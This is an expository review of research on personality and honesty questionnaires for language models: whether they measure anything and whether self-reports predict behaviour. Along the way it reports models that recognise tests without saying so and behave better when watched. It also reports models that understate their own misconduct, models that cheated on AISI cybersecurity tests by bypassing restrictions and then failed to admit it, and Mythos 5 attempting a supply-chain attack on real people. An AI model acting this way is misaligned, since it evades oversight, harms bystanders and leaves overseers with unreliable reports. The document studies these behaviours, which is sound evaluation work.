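A 5 on the item about refusing a bribe looks good whether a person or a model gives it. Desirable responding, which means giving an answer that looks better than an accurate one, is harder to apply to a model because there may be no accurate answer. Researchers could at least check a chatbot's answer to the bribe item by putting the chatbot in charge of a simulated budget and offering it a bribe. They have no such check for "I like to go to parties". *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) uses that item to show that many items assume a body or a will. Ye and colleagues call the general problem construct equivalence, meaning whether a trait is the same thing in a model as in a person, and they use trait names only for patterns in a model's output.

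The concept of faking applies fairly well to language models if it means producing a desired score when told to, since researchers can give the instruction and check the score. Impression management and self-deceptive enhancement are harder to apply because both require a belief about oneself that exists apart from the answer, and researchers can't tell from a rating of 1 to 5 whether a model has such a belief.

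A model has nothing obvious to gain while it answers, but post-training rewarded some replies over others. This makes it more like the adults in Hogan and Blickle's theory, who learned while growing up how a decent person talks, than like a job applicant.

### Four explanations of a virtuous answer

Suppose a chatbot strongly agrees that it would never deceive someone for gain. The answer may be accurate, because the model rarely deceives people when it could. Or the model may have learned to describe itself in principled terms because developers favour replies that sound principled, and this training could leave its behaviour elsewhere unchanged.

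The model may also be playing a character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that pre-training teaches a model to imitate many characters, because predicting a story or a forum post requires some understanding of the people in it. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, the model's answer is what a helpful, honest assistant would probably say.

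Their evidence includes experiments in which models trained to write insecure computer code then expressed a wish to harm people. This makes sense if training makes a model more likely to take on the character of someone who would write such code, since a person who plants security holes is more likely to be malicious. When the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, the models did not go on to express such wishes. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant character explains, and they leave open whether the underlying model could have aims of its own.

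Finally, the model may recognise a test and therefore give a better answer than it would if the same subject came up in ordinary use. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness".

The explanations can be true together. Training could produce an honest character whose virtuous answers are accurate. But they lead to different expectations in some experiments:

| Explanation | Tell the model that it is taking a test | Give it a different character | Watch what it does elsewhere |
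|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is accurate | No change | Answers and conduct change together | Conduct matches the answer |
| Training rewarded the words | Little change | Little change | Conduct may not match |
| It is playing a good assistant | Change only if the character would react to a test | Large change | Conduct matches while the model stays in character |
| It recognises a test and adapts | More virtuous answers | No clear prediction | Conduct is worse when nothing looks like a test |

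Even these expectations overlap, because a character can notice that it is being tested. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026), researchers gave models characters to play and put each character through a series of scenarios. The characters often remarked, in character, that someone was evaluating them. The most vocal was a sceptical character designed to be wary of exploitation, which asked whether the evaluator was "cataloging my ethical framework". Each character saw all its scenarios in one conversation, and each scenario ran only once, so the difference between characters is only suggestive.

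### More questions, better answers

*Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) gave the first clear demonstration of desirable answering in language models. The study used a 100-item Big Five questionnaire and varied how many items the model saw at once, starting a new session for each batch so that the model couldn't see earlier ones. When GPT-4 saw more items at once, its answers became more desirable on all five traits.

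| Trait | One item at a time | 20 items at a time | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to experience | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

The average change was 1.20 human standard deviations, about twice the change in people told to make a good impression. A change that large would move an average person above about 88% of the population.

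GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify a personality test from five randomly chosen items more than 90% of the time, while GPT-3.5 did so 45% of the time. When the researchers told GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five test, its answers to single questions shifted about as much as they did when it saw five questions at once. This is the strongest evidence in the study for the fourth explanation, because the item stayed the same and only what GPT-4 was told about the test changed. Rewording the items made little difference, so the models were not just reproducing memorised answers to familiar sentences.

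However, recognition did not predict the size of the shift very well. As the number of items rose from one to ten, GPT-4 shifted by 1.06 standard deviations and Llama 3 by 0.98, but Claude 3 Opus shifted by 0.62 and the smaller Claude 3 Haiku by 0.29. GPT-3.5, which was much worse at recognizing the test, shifted by 0.48.

The single-item answers are also a doubtful standard of honesty. Most were close to 3, the midpoint of the scale, which a model might choose when the prompt gives little indication of what the question is for. A question that is recognizably from a personality test calls for a description of a personality, and the Assistant's personality is pleasant. GPT-4 may have moved from a noncommittal answer to one that fits the Assistant's character, without hiding a less flattering answer.

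A growing tendency to agree with statements could also explain part of the shift. Salecha and colleagues tested this by rewriting the questionnaire so that all the items were reversed, which cut the shift from 1.22 to 0.54 standard deviations. With all the items worded positively, it was 1.15. A tendency to agree moves the scores in opposite directions in these two versions, so averaging them should roughly cancel it, leaving a shift of about 0.85 towards the desirable answer. This estimate is rough because the reversed items contained negations, which language models can misread, but it suggests that most of the shift did not come from a tendency to agree.

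### What models can do when told to look good

Okada and colleagues dealt with the lack of an accurate answer by telling each model to answer as 50 invented personas with known Big Five profiles. They based the profiles on how the traits go together in real people, and turned each one into a list of adjectives with modifiers such as "very" or "a bit". They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

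Every persona took the test under two instructions, one to answer as honestly as possible and the other to give a really good impression. It also took the test in two formats. In one, the model rated 60 statements separately from 1 to 7. In the other, it saw the same statements in 30 pairs and marked which of the two fitted better and by how much. To form the pairs, the researchers had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate each statement's desirability on a nine-point scale, then matched statements from different traits whose ratings differed by no more than 0.18 points.

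The nine models and five traits gave 45 comparisons between honest answers and answers meant to look good. The answers shifted significantly in the desirable direction in all 45 comparisons with the rating scale, but in only 4 with the matched pairs.

The other 41 shifts weren't necessarily zero. Okada and colleagues divided the average shift by the standard deviation of the individual shifts, and they set a strict threshold for significance because they made so many comparisons. With 50 personas, a shift had to reach about 0.5 on this measure to be significant. Some models still shifted noticeably in the forced-choice format, so the format greatly reduced faking but didn't eliminate it.

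A format could also prevent faking by making everyone's scores alike, so the researchers checked whether the scores still reflected the assigned profiles. For most models, forced-choice scores correlated with the true profiles at 0.50 or more, though ratings usually did better. The comparison was somewhat unfair to forced choice because it yielded 30 answers instead of 60.

Okada and colleagues describe the look-good instruction as a stress test. A model that gives better answers when told to make a good impression is following instructions, which doesn't show that it would do the same unprompted. Experiments that tell people to fake have the same limit, but it is more serious for an assistant model because post-training rewards following instructions.

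The honest condition can't show how a model answers as itself, because "honest" there meant true to the persona, and no other condition tested this. The accuracy check would also miss a bias that all the personas shared. If a model made every persona half a point too agreeable, the scores would correlate just as well with the true profiles.

### Recognising a questionnaire

A language model may have encountered a personality test's items, its scoring key and hundreds of papers about it in its training data, whereas most people who take the test have never seen the key. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) examined how much 21 models had learned about four common questionnaires on personality, values, moral concerns and dark traits.

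Given an item with its most important word removed, the models supplied the word 39% of the time on average, and GPT-5 did so 79% of the time. The models were much better at identifying which trait an item measures, scoring 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Many could also hit a target score on request. GPT-5 missed by an average of 0.10 points, whereas random answers on a five-point scale would miss by about 1.73.

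Desirable answering seems to depend less on remembering the exact items than on understanding them. When Han and colleagues asked models to write out an item from its number alone, the average result was no closer to the real item than a short definition of the trait was. The wording of an item such as "is talkative" also makes clear what it measures. A model that has never seen an honesty questionnaire could still work out the most desirable answers, as most people can.

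Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, tested whether obvious wording shapes a model's answers. They rewrote 84 items to hide what they measured, changing "is talkative", for instance, to "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". On average across eight models, the trait an item belonged to explained 49% of the differences between a model's answers to the items in the original Big Five test, and 24% in the disguised version. The drop was smaller and less certain for a questionnaire about values. Some of the drop may have come from the rewriting itself, since a longer description can also be a worse measure of the trait.

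A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for a pattern in the internal activity of six openly available models that distinguished test prompts from real users' messages. Given one of each, they could use the best pattern to tell which was which more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's replies to test prompts showed no sign of awareness, and the strength of the internal pattern barely predicted which replies showed one. The pattern may partly reflect differences in subject and style between test prompts and real messages.

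Larger commercial models can recognise an evaluation without saying so. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, in which the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed any awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified fewer evaluations and disclosed awareness more often. A chatbot that fills in an honesty questionnaire without comment may therefore still have recognised it as a test.

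To show that a model is engaging in impression management, researchers would need evidence that it represents a less flattering answer as the accurate one, that it recognises the test, and that this recognition makes it give the more flattering answer. Salecha's experiments provide good evidence of recognition and some evidence that it affects the answers, but none that GPT-4 represented a less flattering answer as the accurate one.

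Heidari and colleagues manipulated the internal pattern in four models and found that strengthening it made the models mention testing more often, but they did not look at questionnaire answers. Weakening the pattern while a model rates its own honesty would show whether recognizing a test raises the score, but not which of the two scores was accurate.

### What post-training changes

Comparing models before and after post-training helps isolate the effect of rewarding certain answers. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports that models trained to follow instructions score about 1.5 standard deviations higher on openness than pre-trained ones, half a standard deviation higher on agreeableness and one standard deviation lower on neuroticism. Their answers also vary less when researchers repeat the questions. Song and colleagues compared matching versions of the same models and found that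 scores on socially valued traits rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, with no consistent change in which replies to everyday queries the models favoured.

Some developers shape a model's self-description directly. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) describes character training as a standard part of commercial post-training and presents an open version that uses artificially generated introspective text. If a developer trains a model on statements about how much it values honesty, a high honesty score is expected and by itself is weak evidence of what else the training achieved.

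In Song's four matched pairs, post-training seems to have taught the models how to respond to a value they could easily recognise. On the values questionnaire, it raised the share of variation in answers explained by the value an item measured from 42% to 61%, but with the disguised items the share stayed at 45%. The evidence is thin, because with only four pairs even a perfectly consistent result can't reach the usual threshold for significance, and the Big Five test showed no consistent pattern.

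A similar problem affects surveys that try to hide their purpose. In a factorial survey experiment, people judge short descriptions in which many details vary at random, such as a flat-hunter's job, hobby, gender and sexual orientation. Researchers then estimate how much each detail affected the judgement. Because so many details vary, respondents are less likely to notice that the survey is about prejudice.

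*Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, 2026) compared human answers with those of eleven models in four such experiments. In one, about 500 people imagined being landlords and rated on a five-point scale how likely they were to invite an applicant to a viewing. They rated trans women 0.21 points lower than otherwise identical men who were not trans. The six post-trained models rated trans women the same as those men or up to 0.15 points higher.

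The same models still showed prejudice in the researchers' other tests. When a question gave too little information to answer, they tended to choose the stereotyped answer. When they continued the opening of an encyclopedia article, they produced more toxic text about African Americans than about European Americans. Weeber and colleagues suggest that words such as "trans" trigger approving answers learned in post-training. If so, a format that makes people less guarded would give models an obvious cue for such answers.

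This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by training models. The large Llama model fits it well, since the base version rated trans women 0.18 points lower and the post-trained version rated them 0.05 points higher. Mistral doesn't fit, because its base model already rated them 0.17 points higher. Base models also gave many unusable replies, so their results are less reliable.

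### Is there a profile to distort?

All of this assumes that a model's answers reflect some trait, accurately or not. Meyer and colleagues argue that they mostly don't. They gave 56 models a 300-item Big Five test and separated two influences on the answers. A trait should make a respondent agree with regular items and disagree with reversed ones. A response bias pushes both answers the same way, whatever the items say. Using the answers before reversal,

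trait = midpoint + (average on regular items − average on reversed items) / 2

bias = (average on regular items + average on reversed items) / 2 − midpoint

Suppose a model answers honesty items on a scale from 1 to 5. It averages 4.0 on regular items, such as the one about refusing a bribe, and 3.6 on reversed items, such as the one about laughing at bad jokes to get something. Its trait estimate is 3.2 and its bias is 0.8. A researcher could make this model look honest or dishonest by choosing the items, because its honesty score would be 4.0 with only regular items and 2.4, after reverse-scoring, with only reversed items. On the ten-item HEXACO scale, which has six reversed items, it would score 3.04.

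Bias accounted for 81 to 90% of the differences between models on the five traits, compared with 9 to 16% of the differences between people. Five models gave the same number to every item. Across 29 personality and risk tests, the models' answers looked consistent when nearly all the items pointed the same way, but consistency fell to about zero when half were reversed. Newer commercial models were less biased than openly available ones, but still more biased than people.

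These percentages describe differences between models, so they don't rule out a virtuous character that all models share. If every model were equally honest, bias would explain all of the differences. But Meyer and colleagues found that the models' trait estimates clustered near the midpoint, which a shared virtuous character should not produce. They gave the models one item at a time in this test, and GPT-4's answers were also near the middle when Salecha and colleagues did the same.

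The bias doesn't look like desirable responding either. Some models leaned towards agreement and others towards disagreement, whereas giving desirable answers means agreeing with some items and disagreeing with others. Meyer and colleagues point out that a model that always chose the desirable answer would appear in their analysis to have a strong trait. Careful wording can therefore remove the bias they found and still leave desirable responding, the distortion that matters most for honesty.

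Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, found a different common influence. They gave 50 models 45 questionnaires, covering subjects as different as empathy, mindfulness and values. The single dimension that best captured how the models' scores differed accounted for 47.1% of the variation. The overall HEXACO score had one of the strongest correlations with this dimension, at 0.93 ignoring sign, and a desirable responding questionnaire reached 0.91.

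To interpret the dimension, human raters judged the content of 289 items. Models at one end were more willing to claim feelings, bodily sensations and other inner experiences, while those at the other end agreed more with socially desirable statements. Part of the apparent personality difference between two models may therefore come from how readily each talks about itself as if it were human. The content ratings explained only 22.1% of the variation in how strongly items were related to the dimension.

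These findings are a bigger obstacle than faking for a researcher comparing two chatbots' honesty scores. The researcher needs to know whether the higher score reflects honesty at all before asking whether it is inflated.

### One model, many respondents

It is less clear who the respondent is when a language model takes a test than when a person does, because the text before the questions can change the character that answers. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), telling models that they were helpful, honest and harmless assistants lowered their scores for Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), one model scored low on all three traits under normal conditions, but adding a single invented word that it had learned in training raised all three scores almost to the top of the scale.

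Neither of that model's scores is obviously a disguise for the other. The large change supports the view that questionnaires measure a character, and it means the question "How honest is this model?" is incomplete unless the researcher specifies the prompt.

The Assistant is still the most sensible character to test, since it is the one most users meet. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that it has a special place inside post-trained models, and that none of 22 other characters could take over its role in the analysis. But a model may drift into other characters, and *The Assistant Axis* (2026) raises the open question of whether this could explain some unusual behaviour. An honesty score for the Assistant wouldn't cover what the model does after such a drift.

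Models have one advantage over people as respondents because they can take a test thousands of times without remembering it, whereas people may recall their earlier answers or get bored. Researchers can give a model the same item in separate sessions, both in a test and in ordinary conversation, and attribute any reliable difference to the setting.

Repeated answers from one model still come from a single respondent. Weeber and colleagues collected 200 answers from each model to every description and analyzed them as a group because they came from the same source. If a chatbot gives an average honesty rating of 4.6 over 200 sessions, the researcher knows very precisely how it answers that item after that prompt. A slightly different prompt might produce an average of 3.9, which repeating the first prompt another thousand times would not reveal.

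## Do language models' answers about themselves predict what they do?

Developers can't observe a language model in every situation where it will be used, and realistic tests of long tasks are expensive to build. It would be much easier to ask the model what it would do. In people, scores on honesty questionnaires predict cheating fairly well when little is at stake. Since 2025, several research teams have tested whether language models' answers about themselves similarly predict their behavior, and most have found a weak link or none.

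### Coherent profiles, unrelated behaviour

*The Personality Illusion* compared questionnaire answers with behaviour in 12 post-trained models. The questionnaires covered the Big Five personality traits and self-regulation (the ability to control oneself and pursue goals). The models' answers fit together much as people's do. For example, self-regulation scores rose with conscientiousness and fell with neuroticism.

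The researchers then gave the models tasks adapted from psychology experiments. One measured risk-taking with a card game. The model was told that some of the 32 cards carried penalties, and it chose how many to turn over. Another task measured sycophancy, a tendency to give in to the user's opinion. The model judged a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a contrary opinion from a user, and the researchers recorded whether it changed its answer.

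In the honesty task, the model answered factual questions, rated its confidence in each answer, and later reviewed the answer and rated its confidence again. It counted as honest if its confidence matched its accuracy and stayed the same on review. A model that was 90% confident but right only 60% of the time would do badly. This is useful to measure, but it has little to do with bribes or flattery, and a model whose confidence perfectly matched its accuracy could still lie to a customer.

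Only about 24% of the links between models' self-rated traits and their behavior on tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction that psychologists find in people, where chance would give 50%. The largest Qwen model was the only one clearly above chance, with 82% of its links in the human direction. Telling a model to be agreeable strongly raised its self-rated agreeableness but hardly changed how often it gave in to users.

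The answers may still have been related to behaviour, since 24% of the links were significant and chance alone would produce about 5% at the usual threshold. The human pattern may also be the wrong standard for a model. Even in people, broad traits predict single behaviours poorly, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20, so the Big Five may have been the wrong questionnaire.

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) matched the questions to the behaviour much more closely in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*. They took 155 statements from questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and reworded them as advice. For example, a statement about putting yourself in the shoes of someone who has upset you became a recommendation that people should do so. From each statement they produced up to 16 scenarios in which a user must choose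 between an action that fits the statement and one that goes against it. Human annotators checked the scenarios and kept 2,262. The models rated the statements and, in their own words, advised the users in the scenarios.

Taubenfeld and colleagues compared language models' ratings of themselves on four traits with the advice the models gave. Models that rated themselves higher on a trait than other models often did not show more of it in their advice. This comparison used only scenarios that divided human annotators, so an obviously right answer could not have overridden a model's usual tendency. All 25 models also rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. This is weaker evidence of a mismatch, because the share of impulsive advice depends on how tempting the scenarios make the impulsive option. None of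 the four traits is honesty, and a model that gives impulsive advice may not act impulsively itself.

### Items written for language models

Many items in questionnaires written for humans make little sense for a chatbot. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, therefore wrote 300 new items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation. Factor analysis found five traits: Responsiveness, Deference, Boldness, Guardedness (caution about ambiguous requests) and Verbosity. Items for the same trait agreed closely, and the same five traits appeared in both halves of the data, so the questionnaire was excellent by the usual internal standards.

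To measure behaviour, Contreras gave each of the 25 models 20 everyday prompts and collected five replies to each prompt, 2,500 in all. Three language models rated all 2,500 replies on the same five traits, and 151 people rated 300 of them. The human and model raters agreed reasonably well about how the 25 models behaved, with an average correlation of 0.51. The 25 models' answers about themselves correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18).

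Human ratings were most reliable for guardedness, and their correlation with the models' self-descriptions on that trait was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less cautious than the average model, but people rated it slightly more cautious than average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as a little less cautious than average, but people rated it nearly two standard deviations above average.

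Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40 between self-reports and human ratings. Because human ratings contain error, the highest correlation even a perfect self-report could be expected to reach is roughly the square root of the ratings' reliability. For Verbosity the reliability was 0.31, so the limit is about 0.56, and the self-reports reached about 71% of it. But the confidence interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70, and self-rated verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12).

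With only 25 models, a moderate link for a single trait such as Boldness remains possible. The average across traits is harder to explain by the small sample. The failure to predict behaviour can't be due to human vocabulary, since the items described chatbot behaviour. The question format also mattered a great deal. When Contreras measured the same tendencies with short scenarios instead of ratings, the two resulting rankings of the models were unrelated (correlation −0.07).

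A developer who uses one language model to check another's self-description could easily miss this problem. On Responsiveness, models' self-reports correlated at 0.53 with language models' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's ratings. The difference was barely statistically significant, and it was one of many tested. It may arise because the models describing themselves and the models judging them learned a similar picture of a good assistant.

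### Does a model know itself, or AI in general?

A model can predict its own behaviour correctly using only general knowledge about chatbots. For example, it might predict that it would give in to a pushy user more often about obscure law than about simple arithmetic. That is probably true of most chatbots, and anyone who has read about them could make the same prediction. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, therefore asked models the same questions first about their own behaviour and then about "capable AI agents in general".

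The researchers used nine behaviour tests. Six covered lying under pressure, sycophancy, discrimination, misuse of a forbidden tool, choosing a wrong answer because it earns more points, and blackmail or similar acts when an agent's goals are under threat. Two put the model in the role of an airline's customer service agent and recorded how often it broke company policy and how often it passed the customer to a human. The last measured knowledge. The 12 models counted in the study were nine distinct models, because Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were each counted twice, with and without step-by-step reasoning.

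In each test, Blandfort and Pawar measured how often the model misbehaved in a range of situations, then asked it to predict those rates. They examined both the correlation between the predicted and actual rates and the average error. Suppose a model lies in 10, 20, 40 and 50% of cases in four situations, and predicts 5, 10, 20 and 25%. The predictions correlate perfectly with its behaviour, so they show where it is most likely to lie, but they are 15 percentage points too low on average.

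The average correlations with a model's actual behaviour were:

| What the predictor saw | Model asked about itself | Model asked about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Seeing the exact questions improved predictions, but asking the model about itself did not. A model's predictions correlated almost as strongly with other models' behaviour (0.25) as with its own (0.27). Models given records of their own past behaviour reached a correlation of 0.19, while Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.28 with the same records. The best predictor of a model's behaviour was the average behaviour of the other models (0.53), which does not require asking any model for a prediction.

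The results for lying were similar. A model's actual lying correlated at 0.08 with its description of when it would lie, at 0.25 with its description of AI agents in general, and at 0.73 with other models' actual lying. These figures are rough because they come from only nine kinds of situation.

The comparison is fair only if models differ from one another, since otherwise there is nothing personal to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the share of the reliable variation that is specific to a model:

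share specific to the model = 1 − (*r* / *c*)²

Here *r* is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the others, and *c* is the highest correlation that measurement error allows. For lying, *r* was 0.73, so if *c* were 0.95, the share would be 1 − (0.73 / 0.95)², or about 41%. The share was only about 4% for the knowledge test, because all models find the same subjects hard, so a model's failure to predict its own results there is little evidence that it lacks self-knowledge. In the airline tests the share was as high as 97%, and self-reports still failed to predict behaviour.

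Some formats that protect human respondents had mixed success with language models. Asking a model in which of two situations it was more likely to misbehave raised the correlation from 0.04 to 0.22. A list experiment, which asks only how many items on a list apply, did not improve it. The forced choice may have helped because it kept the model from denying all misbehavior. When asked directly, Llama 3.3 predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer in any subject, so its answers gave no way to rank the subjects by risk.

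### The flattering first person

Models made more favorable predictions when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. On the six tests where a high rate is harmful, the rates they predicted for themselves were 15 percentage points lower. This gap shrank to 9 points when the models saw the exact questions. On the knowledge test, where a high score is good, they predicted higher scores for themselves.

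The modest-looking rates did not match the models' measured behaviour. From a description alone, models understated their harmful behaviour by about 19 points on average, and by 42 points for misuse of a forbidden tool. Most personality items have no accurate answer to compare a model's rating with, but these questions did, and the models' answers were more flattering than the accurate ones. This is the clearest evidence so far of desirable responding in language models. It does not show impression management, because Blandfort and Pawar could not fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting. They had predicted in advance that models would understate harm, but they added the comparison with AI agents in general after seeing the results.

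The correlation of 0.04 may slightly understate how well models predict their own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar had to drop nine combinations of model and test because the misbehaviour never occurred, and a correlation can't be calculated when nothing varies. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, for example, never resorted to blackmail, so "I would never do that" would have been correct. The study is stronger evidence that models don't know *when* they will misbehave than that all their denials are false. Larger models described themselves no more accurately than smaller ones, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest improvement.

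Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn how AI assistants behave from text about assistants, and that nothing in their training rewards them for tracking their own habits. A model that lies in one case out of five may not have stored that rate as a fact it can retrieve.

Asking a model about its state can also change that state. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, had eight small models rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were "right now", and compared the ratings with patterns in the models' internal activity. The question shifted those patterns by about three standard deviations. Where a rating was clearly related to the matching pattern, the pattern explained about 14% of the variation in ratings when measured after the question, but only 2% when measured before it. A question about the length of the last reply shifted the patterns just as much, so the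 effect isn't specific to questions about feelings. These findings may not apply to honesty, which isn't a passing mood, or to today's best models, which are far larger than any tested here. Still, they give a reason to doubt that a model's rating reflects a state that existed before the question.

### Questions about one specific behaviour

The strongest contrary evidence comes from asking narrower questions. In people, the intention to do a particular thing correlates with doing it at about 0.47, well above the correlation for broad traits. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models questionnaires about such specific intentions. For example, they asked whether a model intended to turn over cards carefully in a particular card game, rather than whether it was cautious in general. The tasks were much the same as in *The Personality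 Illusion*, an earlier paper by several of the same researchers.

Each model answered the questionnaire and did the task either in one conversation, where it could see its earlier answers, or in two separate ones.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty (stated confidence) | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Stereotyped associations | −0.59 | −0.66 |

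In the same conversation, the first three correlations are similar to or higher than those in research on people. Correlations for the Big Five were no higher than 0.07 on the same tasks. The negative correlations for stereotypes mean that stronger intentions to avoid bias went with more biased associations, which psychologists sometimes find in people too.

A link between answers and behaviour within one conversation can mislead, as the sycophancy results show. The questionnaire asked models to evaluate one of two policies, either using independent judgement or deferring when uncertain. After evaluating the independent-judgement policy, they almost never gave in to the user's contrary opinion. In a fresh conversation, some of the same models, including Qwen 235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, gave in most of the time. The questionnaire had worked like an instruction, so a safety team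 that ran it just before a sycophancy test would have seen much less sycophancy than users do.

Models' self-reports predicted honesty better than sycophancy, partly because the honesty behaviour was steadier. Across the two kinds of session, a model's honesty results correlated at 0.45 and its sycophancy results at −0.02. As before, "honesty" had a narrow meaning, covering only whether a model's stated confidence matched its accuracy and stayed stable on review. A model could do both perfectly and still deceive a user about anything other than its confidence.

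The way Kocielnik and colleagues calculated the correlation is another reason for caution. There were about 54 observations per model, 27 for each policy, and the researchers scored behaviour differently for the two policies. If a model endorses stable confidence more strongly and also happens to do better on the score for stability, the two groups together will show a positive correlation, even if the answers predict nothing within either group. Kocielnik and colleagues call the honesty result provisional for a related reason: the two policies are not opposites, so they don't allow a clean comparison.

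The models also differed widely from these averages. Over all four tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B still showed a clearly positive correlation between self-reports and behaviour when the two were measured in separate conversations, both at about 0.65. Qwen 235B's correlation fell from 0.72 in the same conversation to −0.14 in separate ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers about honesty correlated negatively with its behaviour even in the same conversation, at −0.73. Giving the models detailed characters to play made their self-reports more consistent, but it did not make behaviour match self-reports in any of the other nine models, and it lowered the correlation for honesty from 0.53 to 0.38.

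These studies disagree less than their main results appear to, because they correlate different things. Blandfort and Pawar tested whether a model's answers identify the situations in which it misbehaves. Kocielnik and colleagues mostly tested whether a model's behaviour follows its answers as the settings and the policy change. Contreras tested whether models with better self-reports behave better, which is what someone choosing between two chatbots needs to know, and the result was discouraging. Kocielnik and colleagues, however, say that differences between models' self-reports do go with differences in behaviour. Both could be right, since a question about one card game is much narrower than a trait such as Boldness. None of these studies compared how honest each model says it is with how often it lies.

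### Comparing statements with beliefs

Researchers can test honesty without relying on self-descriptions by checking whether a model asserts something it otherwise treats as false. Blandfort and Pawar tested lying with the MASK benchmark (Ren et al., 2025), which works this way. Researchers first ask the model a neutral question to find out what it believes, then pressure it to say something else and look for a contradiction.

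In an invented example, a company recalled a heater last year. When researchers ask a model about this neutrally, it answers that there was a recall. They then instruct the model to protect the company's sales, and they have a customer ask about the heater. If the model now answers that there was no recall, it has lied. If it had also given that answer to the neutral question, it would only have been mistaken. A questionnaire can't distinguish the lie from the mistake, and neither can an ordinary test of factual accuracy, which would mark both answers wrong.

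This comes much closer to the everyday meaning of honesty than matching confidence to accuracy does. But it depends on the neutral answer being sincere, and that answer is also a self-report. A model that denied the recall in both settings would pass as honest, whether it was misinformed or consistently deceptive. Asking the neutral question in several ways would help detect inconsistent answers, but not a false answer that the model always gives. How to count a lie told on instructions is also debatable. A model that follows instructions to play a loyal salesman has deceived the customer, but it may never lie without such instructions.

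Scenario tests are easier to run but provide weaker evidence. Yost, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Measure what Matters*, propose them as a more reliable alternative to questionnaires. Experts wrote 20 police scenarios with six reasonable responses each, one for every HEXACO trait, including Honesty-Humility. The resulting trait scores predicted performance on other tests, including a benchmark of truthful answers. But for models, as for people, choosing the honest response from a list mainly requires recognising it, and the model gives up nothing by choosing it.

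### Asking a model what it has just done

Models might report past behaviour better than they predict future behaviour, because the record of what they did is often still in the conversation. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran cybersecurity tests on five leading models, with 475 runs each, and then asked them about their behaviour. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), all five used methods the task did not allow, such as looking up answers online or getting around network restrictions. When AISI asked, they both named what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time.

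AISI doesn't think the models were trying to deceive anyone. A model may not classify a shortcut as cheating, just as a person may not count a white lie as a lie. That can't be the whole explanation, since in some runs the model considered in its written reasoning whether an action was cheating and then went ahead. The true amount of cheating is also unknown, and AISI treats its detected rates as lower bounds because the monitoring system can miss cases.

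A model can act against its stated judgement of a situation, even when the question is very specific. In July 2026, during one of the institute's tests, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (reaching a target by tampering with software it relies on) against real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. It frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the targets were only part of the simulation. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

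Developers could try to train models to report on themselves more accurately. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The models learned to predict the behaviour in those records, but the training also changed how they behaved. For example, a model might learn from its record that it gives in to users 40% of the time, while the training lowers the rate to 25%. Its answer of 40% would then describe its behaviour before the training. A second round of training on new records could change its behaviour again. Models that learned to state their overall rates also became no better at predicting what they would do on particular questions, and learning about one kind of behaviour didn't broadly improve predictions about others.

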